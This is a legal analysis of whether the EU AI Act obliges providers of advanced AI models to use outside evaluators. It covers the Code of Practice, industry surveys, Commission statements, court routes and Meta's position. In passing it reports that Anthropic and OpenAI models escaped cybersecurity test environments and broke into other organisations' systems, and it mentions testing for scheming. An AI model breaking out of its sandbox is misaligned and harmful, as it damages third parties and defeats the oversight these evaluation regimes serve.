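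How much stricter the Code is than the Act depends on how the recital is read. If providers may choose freely between internal and independent external testing, signatories agree in Appendix 3.5 to give up a choice that the Act allows them. If the Commission can review that choice, the appendix replaces case-by-case judgment with a general rule and two exceptions, which would match the Act for some models and exceed it for others. The appendix would come close to restating the Act only if providers had to do both kinds of testing wherever suitable, and the drafting history counts against that reading.

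The protection from retaliation has the most doubtful basis in the Act. It is sensible, because evaluators who fear a lawsuit will test and publish less. But nothing in Article 55 regulates a provider's right to sue someone who has tested its model, and no reasonable interpretation of "perform model evaluation" includes a deadline of 30 business days for publication. The Commission could not require a non-signatory to accept these terms merely because they appear in the Code. A signatory can agree to them, just as a company can agree by contract to things the law does not require.

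Microsoft also objected that reporting "near misses", events that could have become serious incidents but did not, went beyond the Act, because Article 55(1)(c) covers serious incidents. This objection was better founded than the one to outside evaluators, because the Act limits the reporting duty to serious incidents but does not limit who may test a model. Each measure in the Code therefore has to be compared with the Act separately, since even if the reporting rule exceeded the Act, that would not show that Appendix 3.5 does.

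The distinction limits what the Commission can fairly demand of a company that has not signed the Code. If the company's internal team is likely to miss certain errors, for instance because the same people built the safeguards and designed the tests, the Commission can ask under Article 55 how the company checked for them. Using outside evaluators would be one good answer. But the Commission cannot fault the company merely for not following Appendix 3.5, because the company never promised to follow it.

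## Whether industry practice turns external evaluation into a duty

Neither the negotiators nor the Code of Practice created a general duty to use outside evaluators, but the industry itself might have done so since. Article 55(1)(a) ties a provider's evaluation to the "state of the art", which moves as the field develops, without any change to the law. Supporters of a duty can therefore argue as follows:

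1. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.
2. The leading developers now have outsiders test their models before release.
3. A provider that tests only in-house therefore falls below the state of the art and breaches the article.

The argument relies on binding words rather than a recital. It can also be reconciled with the drafting history, since practice could have moved beyond what negotiators chose in 2023. But step 2 is true of only a few companies, and step 3 follows from it only with a further assumption about what "state of the art" covers.

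### How many developers use outside testers

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, compared eight developers' use of external testing before release. It relied on the companies' own documents and their answers to a survey. Five reported some outside testing: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute found no mention of such testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

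The five companies' practices differed considerably. OpenAI listed nine outside testers for GPT-5, although one was the red team of Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor. Google DeepMind and xAI reported using outsiders but did not name them. Z.ai's tester, an academy that answers to a Chinese government ministry, covered "general safety issues".

The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covered nine developers. The institute collected public material up to 3 June 2026, mainly system cards (the technical reports that companies publish with their models), and sent each company 35 questions. Five companies replied. Four developers named outsiders who had tested a model before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, this time, Meta. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such testing. The institute found no evidence of such testing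 for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

The count fell from five of eight companies to four of nine, while the number that named their testers rose from three to four. The fall is weak evidence of a decline in outside testing, because xAI, which disclosed its outside testing in the 2025 survey, did not return the 2026 one and may have continued testing without disclosing it. The counts could also be too high, because the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and assumes that their official reports are truthful.

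The four-out-of-nine figure also doesn't measure how common outside testing is among the providers that Article 55 covers, because the institute chose companies for their position on a public leaderboard, their continued investment and their region, without asking whether they sell a systemic-risk model in the EU. The fairest version of step 2 is that four of the best-known developers use outside testers and that the rest of the industry, as far as public documents show, mostly does not.

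The institute also checked whether outside experts had reviewed each company's own safety evaluations, which is a more demanding standard. It found no such review at any of the nine companies.

### What the outsiders tested

The 2026 system cards, as the Future of Life Institute summarised them, vary considerably in scope. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 names one outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, which received an early version of the model for open-ended cybersecurity testing. The UK institute also looked for behaviour relevant to misalignment, with full access to the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports tests by several organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found no evidence that the version it examined posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than earlier models did. Meta's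 card for Muse Spark also summarises findings from Apollo.

The institute's 2026 evidence is very uneven across the Code's four main systemic risks.

| Systemic risk | Developers reporting outside tests before release |
|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Loss of human control | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Google DeepMind; OpenAI and Meta for biological risks |
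| Harmful manipulation | Google DeepMind |

If industry practice can create a duty to evaluate externally, it is much more likely to do so for hacking than for manipulation, where only one company follows the practice.

Not all of this testing was independent in the AI Office's sense either. When the institute asked companies about their ties to each tester, OpenAI identified only three with neither financial ties to it nor a material commercial dependence on it: the American and British government institutes and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both stated that payment never depends on the result, but they control much of what the public learns. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary and has the final say on it.

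### Short and shallow access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., January 2026) classifies the kinds of access that outside evaluators can have, drawing on published evaluation reports, existing standards, the research literature and discussions with experts. The paper does not count firms, so it cannot show how common external testing is, but it does show that the testing was often limited, even at companies that invited it.

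Evaluators often had only "black-box" access, meaning they could question a model and read its answers but not look inside it. Many had days rather than weeks. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the Code's 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with so little time can usually find only obvious weaknesses and cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 figures, the longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave anyone was two to three weeks, or at most 15 business days, still less than the Code's 20.

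Charnock and colleagues then matched three levels of access to the three benchmarks that the Code uses for "appropriate" access:

- Black-box access with minimal information about the model corresponds to "best practice".
- "Grey-box" access corresponds to the "state of the art". Evaluators can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, can train it further on their own data, and receive substantial information about it.
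- "White-box" access, with full sight of the internal workings and comprehensive information, corresponds to "more innovative" processes.

The highest level of access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in 2026 was to a model version without safety training or with its filters switched off. Charnock and colleagues class both as black-box access. On their scale, outside testing at these two leading developers was therefore best practice but not yet the state of the art, at least for model access. This is awkward for step 2, because leading developers' practice cannot fall short of the state of the art if it defines it. However, the scale is the researchers' own, and they expect the standards behind it to change.

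They also remarked that companies often undertake external assessments voluntarily. This fairly describes how the practice began, but their examples date from 2024, before Article 55 applied, so the remark is not much help in interpreting the article.

### Whether "protocols and tools" include the tester

Even if all nine developers used outside testers, that practice would make external evaluation a duty only if "protocols and tools" included the tester. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3.1 Pro illustrates why the phrase need not. To check whether the model could speed up AI research, the company itself ran RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, using METR's software for letting a model work through a task in steps. Outsiders developed both the tasks and the software. A provider that competently applies the best outside methods has a good claim to have met the article's words.

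The claim is weaker where the test method itself requires a separate tester. A test with secret questions works only if the people who train the model have not seen them. The company could have a few isolated employees write and keep the questions, but a regulator would have to trust that they stayed isolated. Outsiders may also notice a blind spot that the company's staff share, or a danger threshold that the staff have set too high, and a protocol applied by the same staff can't be relied on to reveal either. So "protocols and tools" can sometimes cover the choice of tester, but only for particular tests, which falls well short of step 3.

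### How many firms make a state of the art

A provider will also object that four companies are too few. Whether that is a good objection depends on what "state of the art" means, and the Act does not define the term.

For high-risk systems, Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, a phrase the European Commission repeated when it requested technical standards for those systems. Article 55 leaves out "generally acknowledged", so a provider cannot insist that a method counts only if nearly everyone in the field accepts it. Similarly, in *Kalkar* (1978), a case about a nuclear reactor, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that a "state of the art" test moves the legal standard to the front of technical development, so general acceptance alone is not decisive. That judgment does not bind the EU's courts, which give terms in EU law their own meaning.

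The Code's definition of "state of the art" points in the same direction. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for companies that want to follow the Code, quotes it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Under this definition it hardly matters how many firms use a method, since one used by two or three could be at the forefront and one used by every firm might be only best practice. The word "governance" also supports the case for a duty, because who tests a model is a question of governance as much as of technology.

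But a voluntary Code can't determine the meaning of a term in the Act. Article 55(1)(a) also requires the protocols to be "standardised", which the newest methods seldom are, so a method has to be both advanced and settled enough for others to repeat. External evaluation was hardly settled in 2026. The European Commission reported in October that the AI Office was still working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. For embedded evaluation, the Office was asking experts more basic questions, including who should grade the evaluators, how long they should have access, and on what grounds a provider may redact their findings (European Commission, November 2026).

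Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code and so promised to use outside evaluators. Part of what the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 may be companies keeping that promise. If their conduct then set the state of the art for everybody, a company that refused to sign would be bound by a promise that only its competitors made. The argument from industry practice still has some force, because some developers were already using outside evaluators in 2024, before the Code existed. But the Commission would do better to rely on that earlier practice, or on the reasons for it, than on a count of the companies that use outside evaluators now.

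The argument against this is that if industry practice set the legal standard, companies would be writing their own law and could lower the standard by cutting back together. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, an opinion article by Martino Lena (2026), argues that what counts as compliance still depends partly on the providers' own criteria, and that developers decide for themselves what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Practice does sometimes decline. Google DeepMind gave at least one outside tester more than three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave nobody more than three weeks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the later model may have needed less testing. A court that wanted to protect the public would have good reason to ask which methods work best rather than which are common.

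### No harmonised standard to settle it

A harmonised standard could settle much of this argument by specifying when a provider needs outside testers. The Act provides for such standards for general-purpose models too, but the work so far has been on high-risk systems. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC covers the Act's high-risk provisions, and the drafting is behind schedule, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out a plan to have the requested standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, with a small group of experts finishing the six most delayed drafts.

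Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the standard EN 18286:2026 as applicable from 14 October 2026. The underlying Commission decision concerns high-risk systems, so it gives no guidance on Article 55.

Standards for general-purpose models are further off. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November, in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, that the Commission was holding them back to test the Code first, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. If that timetable holds, then for several more years the AI Office and perhaps the courts will have to work out the state of the art from research, practice and the Code.

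Because of the delay, neither providers nor the Commission can cite a recognised standard to settle whether in-house testing is enough. The delay also makes it unlikely that "standardised protocols" in Article 55(1)(a) means protocols from a harmonised standard, because the duty would then have had no content since August 2025.

### What the state of the art can still require

The argument is stronger as a claim about the quality of testing. Suppose a provider tests its model's hacking abilities with short, self-contained puzzles, while outside firms test comparable models on simulated networks and keep finding abilities that the puzzles miss. OpenAI's outside testers were already simulating network attacks on GPT-5 in 2025. The Commission could fairly say that the provider's protocols no longer reflect the state of the art. It would need to show that a better method was available and that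 the provider did not use it or anything as good, but not that most developers hire outsiders.

If an outside evaluator has a better test, the provider could license it, build its own, or hire the firm that runs it, unless the method works only when an outsider uses it. The results of companies that use outside evaluators are still useful evidence of what a competent evaluation can find.

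## What the Commission has said and done

No harmonised standard sets out what a proper evaluation involves, so providers have to rely on the regulator's statements, which became firmer during 2026. In June the AI Office treated outside evaluators as a matter for the Code of Practice. In October it linked them to Article 55, and in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, called their use an obligation under the Act. By early December the Commission had not opened proceedings against any provider on any grounds.

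### The AI Office's reading of Article 55(1)(b)

When the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on evaluators on 12 June, it described their task as evaluating models and assessing risks "in accordance with the GPAI Code of Practice". A company that had not signed the Code could reasonably have concluded that the workshop did not concern it.

In the European Commission's notice of 21 October about the workshop, the AI Office wrote that involving external evaluators is a key element of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, "as set out in Article 55(1)(b)" and specified in the Code. Unlike the Code, Article 55 applies to every provider of a systemic-risk model.

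Article 55(1)(a) looks like the more natural basis for requiring external evaluation, since outside evaluators mainly test models. But the texts that help a provider most (recital 114, Annex XI and the words "protocols and tools") all concern testing under point (a), and none applies directly to point (b).

The AI Office did not give its full reasoning in the notice, but it wrote that evaluators must be qualified and independent if evaluations are to be "credible input" for assessing and mitigating risk. The argument would roughly be that point (b) requires more than test results, because the provider has to conclude how dangerous its model is and what to do about it. A sound conclusion requires trustworthy evidence, and evidence from the provider's own staff is less trustworthy because of shared blind spots and the company's interest in a reassuring result. On this reasoning, where a mistake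 could be catastrophic, as with help for a biological attack, a provider that relies only on in-house evidence has not properly assessed the risk, however many tests its staff ran.

On this argument, a provider could satisfy point (a) with its own red team and still breach point (b). Recital 114 would be a much weaker defence, because the choice it allows between internal and external testing concerns the evaluations in point (a).

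Point (b) also suits embedded evaluation better. In its call of 27 November, the European Commission described embedded evaluation as "a means of assessing systemic risks" and asked whether evaluators should see training data, logs of a company's internal use of its models, and incident records. Reading such records is a sensible way to assess risks from a model's development and use, which point (b) covers, but it is not adversarial testing.

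The obvious objection is that Article 55(1)(b) does not specify who must evaluate models either, and gives the Commission even less textual support than point (a). If the Act lets a provider test internally where that is appropriate, a court would hesitate to find that the general duty in point (b) removes that choice. The Digital Services Act also weakens the Commission's case, because it covers risk assessment and independent audits in separate articles.

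Distrust of in-house assessment also does not by itself establish a breach. A provider can reduce the conflict of interest without outsiders, for example by letting its testers report to the board or giving a second team the same task without showing it the first team's results. Whether that is enough depends on the model and the company's record, so point (b) does not support a rule that in-house assessment always fails.

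The AI Office may not have meant to propose such a rule. In its sentence, "as set out in" can refer either to the involvement of evaluators or only to assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The first reading would make the sentence inaccurate, because Article 55(1)(b) doesn't mention evaluators. On the second reading, the sentence makes the modest and accurate claim that the article contains the duty to assess and mitigate these risks, the Code gives details, and outsiders are important for doing it well. The second reading is probably the safer one for a short workshop notice, although the wording leaves the AI Office room to claim more later.

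### The workshop of 15 July

The AI Office selected 20 organisations from those that answered its public call, and experts from 19 of them took part online. The Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications (knowledge of the risk and skill in testing for it) and their independence from the provider. Participants responded positively but raised questions and concerns.

The AI Office had a practical reason to care about qualifications. During the summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* attributes the break-ins to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, which gave the models real internet access. A provider could therefore fairly reply to the AI Office that involving outsiders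 can also create risks.

A scoring system is useful only if providers use outside evaluators, but it does not imply that the Act requires them to. Signatories to the Code have promised to use independent, adequately qualified evaluators, and the AI Office would need criteria for judging whether they have done so even if the duty came from the Code alone.

The participants' support is also weak evidence of what the Act requires. The AI Office chose them for their experience in evaluating models or their work on AI governance, and organisations that are paid to evaluate models benefit when providers have to hire them. The AI Office has said that it will also draw on providers' perspectives for the January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. One question for that workshop is whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade embedded evaluators. This would revive part of the Council Presidency's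 October 2023 plan, under which the AI Office would have vetted outside red-testers, but not the part that required providers to use them.

### The first requests for information

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

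Virkkunen described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how much access developers give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, how they monitor a model's use after release, and how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. A law firm's note on Mondaq likewise lists independent external evaluations among the subjects of the questions.

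The question about access would reveal more than a question about whether outside testing took place. For example, a company would have to disclose that an outside laboratory could query its model for a week but could not see how the model works. The question about recommendations is more demanding still, since a company can commission excellent tests and then ignore the results.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask for information it needs to assess compliance with Articles 53 and 55, so the AI Office evidently thinks that a provider's use of outside evaluators is relevant to one of them. That does not mean the Act requires providers to use them. A signatory relies on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, so the AI Office has good reason to ask whether it has kept the Code's commitment on outside evaluators. The AI Office can also ask a non-signatory about outside evaluators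 without assuming that it must use them, since outside testing is one way to evaluate a model well.

#### Guidance on external evaluation

In *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had sent companies, along with the requests, guidance on how to carry out external evaluation. She said it did so because advanced models have become harder to evaluate and the work takes expertise and enough time.

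The press accounts do not describe the guidance, so it is hard to tell whether the AI Office wrote it for signatories, who must use outside evaluators anyway, or for every recipient. Guidance on how to use outside evaluators does not establish that a company must use them.

The guidance could still matter in a dispute. The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, and a company that has received the guidance will struggle to claim it did not know what the AI Office expected. The guidance could also protect a company that follows it. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its discretion when it publishes guidelines on how it will set fines, and cannot depart from them without good reason. Private guidance is a weaker basis for arguing that the Commission is bound, but a company could still say it had relied on the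 regulator's instructions.

#### Conflicting dates and numbers

Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent the requests and how many companies received them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman, while other accounts come from Virkkunen or lawyers.

| Account | Date of the requests | Companies |
|---|---|---|
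| Mätzler | 24 August | No number |
| Euractiv, 26 August | "This week" | More than 30 on copyright; only some providers on safety |
| Borak, 26 August | None given | More than 30 in total |
| Mondaq | 29 August | More than 30 on copyright and training data; no number on safety |
| TVN24, October | None given | About 10 on safety, about 20 on copyright |

The best-supported date for the first requests is Monday 24 August. Mätzler, who represents providers, gives that day, and it fits Virkkunen's remark that the Commission had acted that week. The first requests cannot date from Saturday 29 August, because the press broke the news on 26 August. The law firm that gives 29 August may have taken it from a later announcement or made a mistake.

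Virkkunen's two figures add up to about 30, close to the spokesman's total, so Euractiv and the law firm probably reported the total for both groups as the number of copyright requests. Some doubt remains, because Mätzler's phrase "additional questions" suggests that a company could receive both sets. Either way, the relevant number for outside evaluators is about ten.

According to TVN24, OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Meta, the best-known company to have refused the Code, did not immediately tell Euractiv whether it had received a request, nor did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Mistral. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in the previous months. A provider that received no request therefore cannot infer whether the AI Office is satisfied with its testing.

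### Virkkunen's stronger statements

Virkkunen's remarks in the following months were more definite than the AI Office's notice. In her Dublin speech of 14 October, quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), she only listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests, but the same month she told Reuters that "external experts have to be used".

She was clearest when she spoke to four journalists in Lisbon on 9 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they had used external experts to test their models. She called this "uma obrigação do AI Act", an obligation of the AI Act, and added that a company with a very capable model needs to use such experts.

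If that were the Commission's settled legal position, it would consider a provider that tested only in-house to be already in breach. But the Commission takes its decisions as a body, so one commissioner's answer to journalists does not commit it. ECO also printed her words in Portuguese, and a translation may not show whether she meant "must" or "should". Her prepared speech was milder, and the AI Office's notice, which officials wrote for publication, does not use the word "obligation" for outside evaluators.

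In the same answer, she described monitoring a model after release as another obligation under the Act. Article 55 does not mention such monitoring, though recital 114 does. She may therefore have been using "obligation" for everything the Commission expects under Article 55, including measures that appear only in the recital or the Code. She also spoke of "external experts", who need not be independent.

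Her remarks are better evidence of what the Commission wants. In an interview reported in AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she warned that competitive pressure might lead companies to release products without enough testing. The case for using outside evaluators under Article 55(1)(b) rests on the same concern. The AI Office will probably ask providers that test only in-house to explain why.

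### Replies and further steps

By 9 November the companies had answered the August questions, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Neither side has published them. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, this time about the summer's incidents, in which their models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

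On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg dated the questions about the incidents to October, but Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she gave it three days after the Commission sent the questions.

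The planned proceedings concern the incidents, not the use of outside evaluators. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would bring them under Article 55(1)(b), the provision the AI Office cited in October. A decision could therefore still clarify how thorough an assessment has to be.

The Commission would first have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on a Euronews report, experts think the exemption covers the incidents, but a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute also matters for outside evaluation, most of which takes place before release. If the experts are right, the Commission would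 struggle to intervene while a company was testing an unreleased model. Once the model was on the market, the Commission could still ask whether the company had evaluated it properly beforehand, because the provider would then have to show that it had met Article 55.

Civil society groups want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter called on EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. It also objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build its own capacity to check. This objection is some evidence that the Act does not already oblige every provider to have outsiders test its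 model.

### How the question could reach the Court

The Commission's reading of Article 55 will guide its enforcement, but the Court of Justice decides what the article means. A provider cannot ask the Court to annul the October notice, because the notice is not binding. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court refused for that reason to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling.

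A request for information could lead to an early court test of what Article 55 requires, although it is not a finding of breach. According to Euractiv, companies must answer a request, but the Commission has to send a second one before it can fine them for not answering. If the Commission adopted a binding decision demanding details of outside testing, the provider could challenge it before the General Court, the EU court that hears companies' cases first. The provider might argue that the details were not necessary for checking compliance with Article 55. Companies have won such cases in competition law. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request because the Commission had not explained clearly enough why it wanted the information. But judges can annul a request for poor reasoning without deciding what the underlying duty requires.

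A fine would raise the question more directly, for example if the Commission found that a provider had breached Article 55(1)(b) by testing a model for biological risks only in-house. The implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute has summarised, would give the provider access to the Commission's file during the proceedings. The provider could challenge the fine in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. This can take years. The Commission fined Google over its shopping service in 2017, and the Court of Justice gave final judgment in 2024.

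The outcome of a court challenge could depend on how the Commission framed the breach. If it found that Article 55 always requires outside evaluators, the judges would decide that question of law themselves, and the article's wording and the *Könecke* requirement of a clear legal basis would favour the provider. If it found that this provider's assessment was inadequate and that outside evaluators would have caught the problem, much of the dispute would be technical. EU courts allow the Commission some latitude on complex assessments, although the Court of Justice held in *Tetra Laval* (2005) that they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. If the Commission made this narrower finding, the Court might never rule on whether Article 55 always requires outside evaluators.

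Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, as the note on Mondaq explains, and a complaint could start a case. A national court could also refer the question to the Court of Justice if, for example, a business customer sued a provider over a dangerous model and argued that Article 55 had required outside testing. A competitor might conceivably sue too. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court allowed a fruit trader to enforce EU quality rules against a rival in a national court, but it is unclear whether judges would extend that to Article 55.

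OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to bring the question to the Court, because both have signed the Code and already use outside evaluators. The case would have to come from a provider that tests only in-house and is willing to spend years defending that choice, even though hiring an outside laboratory would probably cost less.

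## What Meta and other non-signatories must show

A company that has not signed the Code has the same duty to evaluate its models as one that has, but it must show in a different way that it has done so. Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models three routes:

- They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears.
- They may comply with a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers.
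- If they do neither, they "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

No harmonised standard for these models exists yet, so a non-signatory such as Meta has only the last route.

### What Article 55(2) asks for

A non-signatory's means of compliance must presumably be adequate to meet the four duties in Article 55(1). Article 55(2) does not require them to be equivalent to the Code. If a signatory and a non-signatory each released a model with new hacking skills, both would have to evaluate it properly. The signatory could point to the outside laboratory it hired under Appendix 3.5, while the non-signatory would have to explain why its own method was good enough.

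The word "demonstrate" in Article 55(2) may create a separate duty. A company that evaluated its model well but told the Commission nothing would arguably infringe that article, and the Commission can fine providers for infringing the relevant provisions of the Act. No court has ruled on this.

Article 55(2) probably does not require a non-signatory to prove its innocence when the Commission wants to fine it. In *Baustahlgewebe* (1998), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must prove the infringements it finds. But in *Aalborg Portland* (2004) the Court added that one side's evidence may require the other to give an explanation, and that if it gives none, the first side may have proved its case. If the AI Office learned that six employees had spent four days testing a model far better at biology than its predecessor, the Commission could treat this as evidence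 of a poor evaluation, and the company would probably lose if it had no explanation.

Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment and does not provide for a certificate of approval, so a company that hears nothing for six months after submitting its explanation cannot assume that the Commission is satisfied. The company also has little excuse for leaving out detail, because Article 55(3) applies the Act's confidentiality rules to the information the Commission obtains, including trade secrets.

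### What the Commission expects

The European Commission explained its approach in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The European Commission (2025) expects a non-signatory to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. It gives the example of a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in a code that the regulators have found adequate. Since this is only an example, a company could base its explanation directly on Article 55 and ignore the Code. The AI Office would then make the comparison itself, probably less sympathetically than the company would.

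Providers submit these reports through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document platform. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as reports on how non-signatories "intend to comply", which suggests that the AI Office wants to see their plans early. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider using other means of compliance must argue that they are adequate.

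Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models so that the Commission can evaluate them. The law firm Paul, Weiss told its clients to expect "enhanced scrutiny". The Commission says the AI Office will need more detail from these companies because it will understand less about how they comply. For signatories, the Commission says it will focus on whether they keep their commitments.

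A company that stays out of the Code to avoid outside evaluators may therefore make an evaluation by the Commission's own evaluators more likely. It can reduce that risk with a thorough report, which gives the AI Office less reason to send further questions.

In its guidelines, the European Commission says it plans to take into account that the field of external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. This helps companies that do not use external evaluators. For example, a non-signatory that looked for one in a narrow specialty and found none could rely on it. The argument will weaken as the field grows and the AI Office decides how to score evaluators.

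### Fines without the Code's discount

Under the guidelines, the Commission may treat commitments that a company has carried out in line with the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine, depending on the circumstances. A non-signatory has made no such commitments, so it cannot benefit from this factor. The guidelines do not treat refusal to sign as an aggravating factor.

Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each hire outside evaluators, give them enough time and report their findings, but both miss the same danger in their models. If the Commission considers €40 million a suitable starting point for both fines, it could reduce the signatory's fine because of these steps. It could also take the non-signatory's steps into account under the general factors in Article 101, which include the nature and gravity of the infringement, but it would not have to treat them as commitments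 under a code.

The Act also lets a non-signatory make commitments later. Under Article 93, a provider in a structured dialogue with the Commission can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider such commitments when it sets a fine. A company that refused the Code in 2025 could therefore promise in 2027 to use outside evaluators for one model without accepting the rest of the Code.

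### Why Meta refused

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, the same day the guidelines came out. Joel Kaplan objected that the Code went beyond the Act. He also shared the concerns of more than 40 large European businesses that had asked the Commission to pause the Act, and he argued that overreach would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and harm companies that build on them. He did not suggest that Meta would disregard the Act itself.

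Meta's reasons for refusing to sign the Code do not help it under Article 55(2), since believing the Code is excessive does not show that Meta's own evaluations are adequate. The refusal also does not show how far Meta's practice differs from the Code, and on outside testing the difference is smaller than one might expect.

### Which of Meta's models the duty covers

Whether Meta has to demonstrate anything about a particular model depends on the model's capabilities, when Meta first offered it in the EU, and whether Meta offers it there at all. The guidelines give a simple formula for the training compute of some language models: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the result is

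6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

almost four times the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. Meta gave the same figure when it released the model in July 2024.

Llama 4, from April 2025, is a less clear case. Its Maverick version uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. This estimate is rough because it leaves out later stages of training and uses a formula designed for models that use all their parameters at once. Meta also trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, but the guidelines do not require a company to count the compute used to train that larger model. Maverick may therefore fall outside the presumption.

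Meta unveiled Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed it could now reach the same capabilities as Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". This claim about efficiency does not reveal how much compute Muse Spark took in total. The total would have to include reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the generation of private synthetic data, since the guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

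Even below the threshold, Muse Spark could be a systemic-risk model, because Article 51 also covers models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. Meta itself wrote in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, that the model performed competitively with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on most of the metrics in its evaluation suite. Meta could argue that the model does not match these rivals, because many of those metrics measure safety and the model's hacking skills were clearly weaker. But its scores on several biology tests were close to theirs.

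The remaining condition is that the model is available in the EU. The Commission considers a model placed on the market when it is first made available through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. Meta would therefore place Muse Spark on the EU market by using it to run its assistant, Meta AI, for users in Spain, or by selling API access to a developer in Paris. The company has kept some models from European businesses before. Its Llama 4 terms deny a licence to companies based in the EU, but this restriction doesn't apply to people who use a finished product that contains the model.

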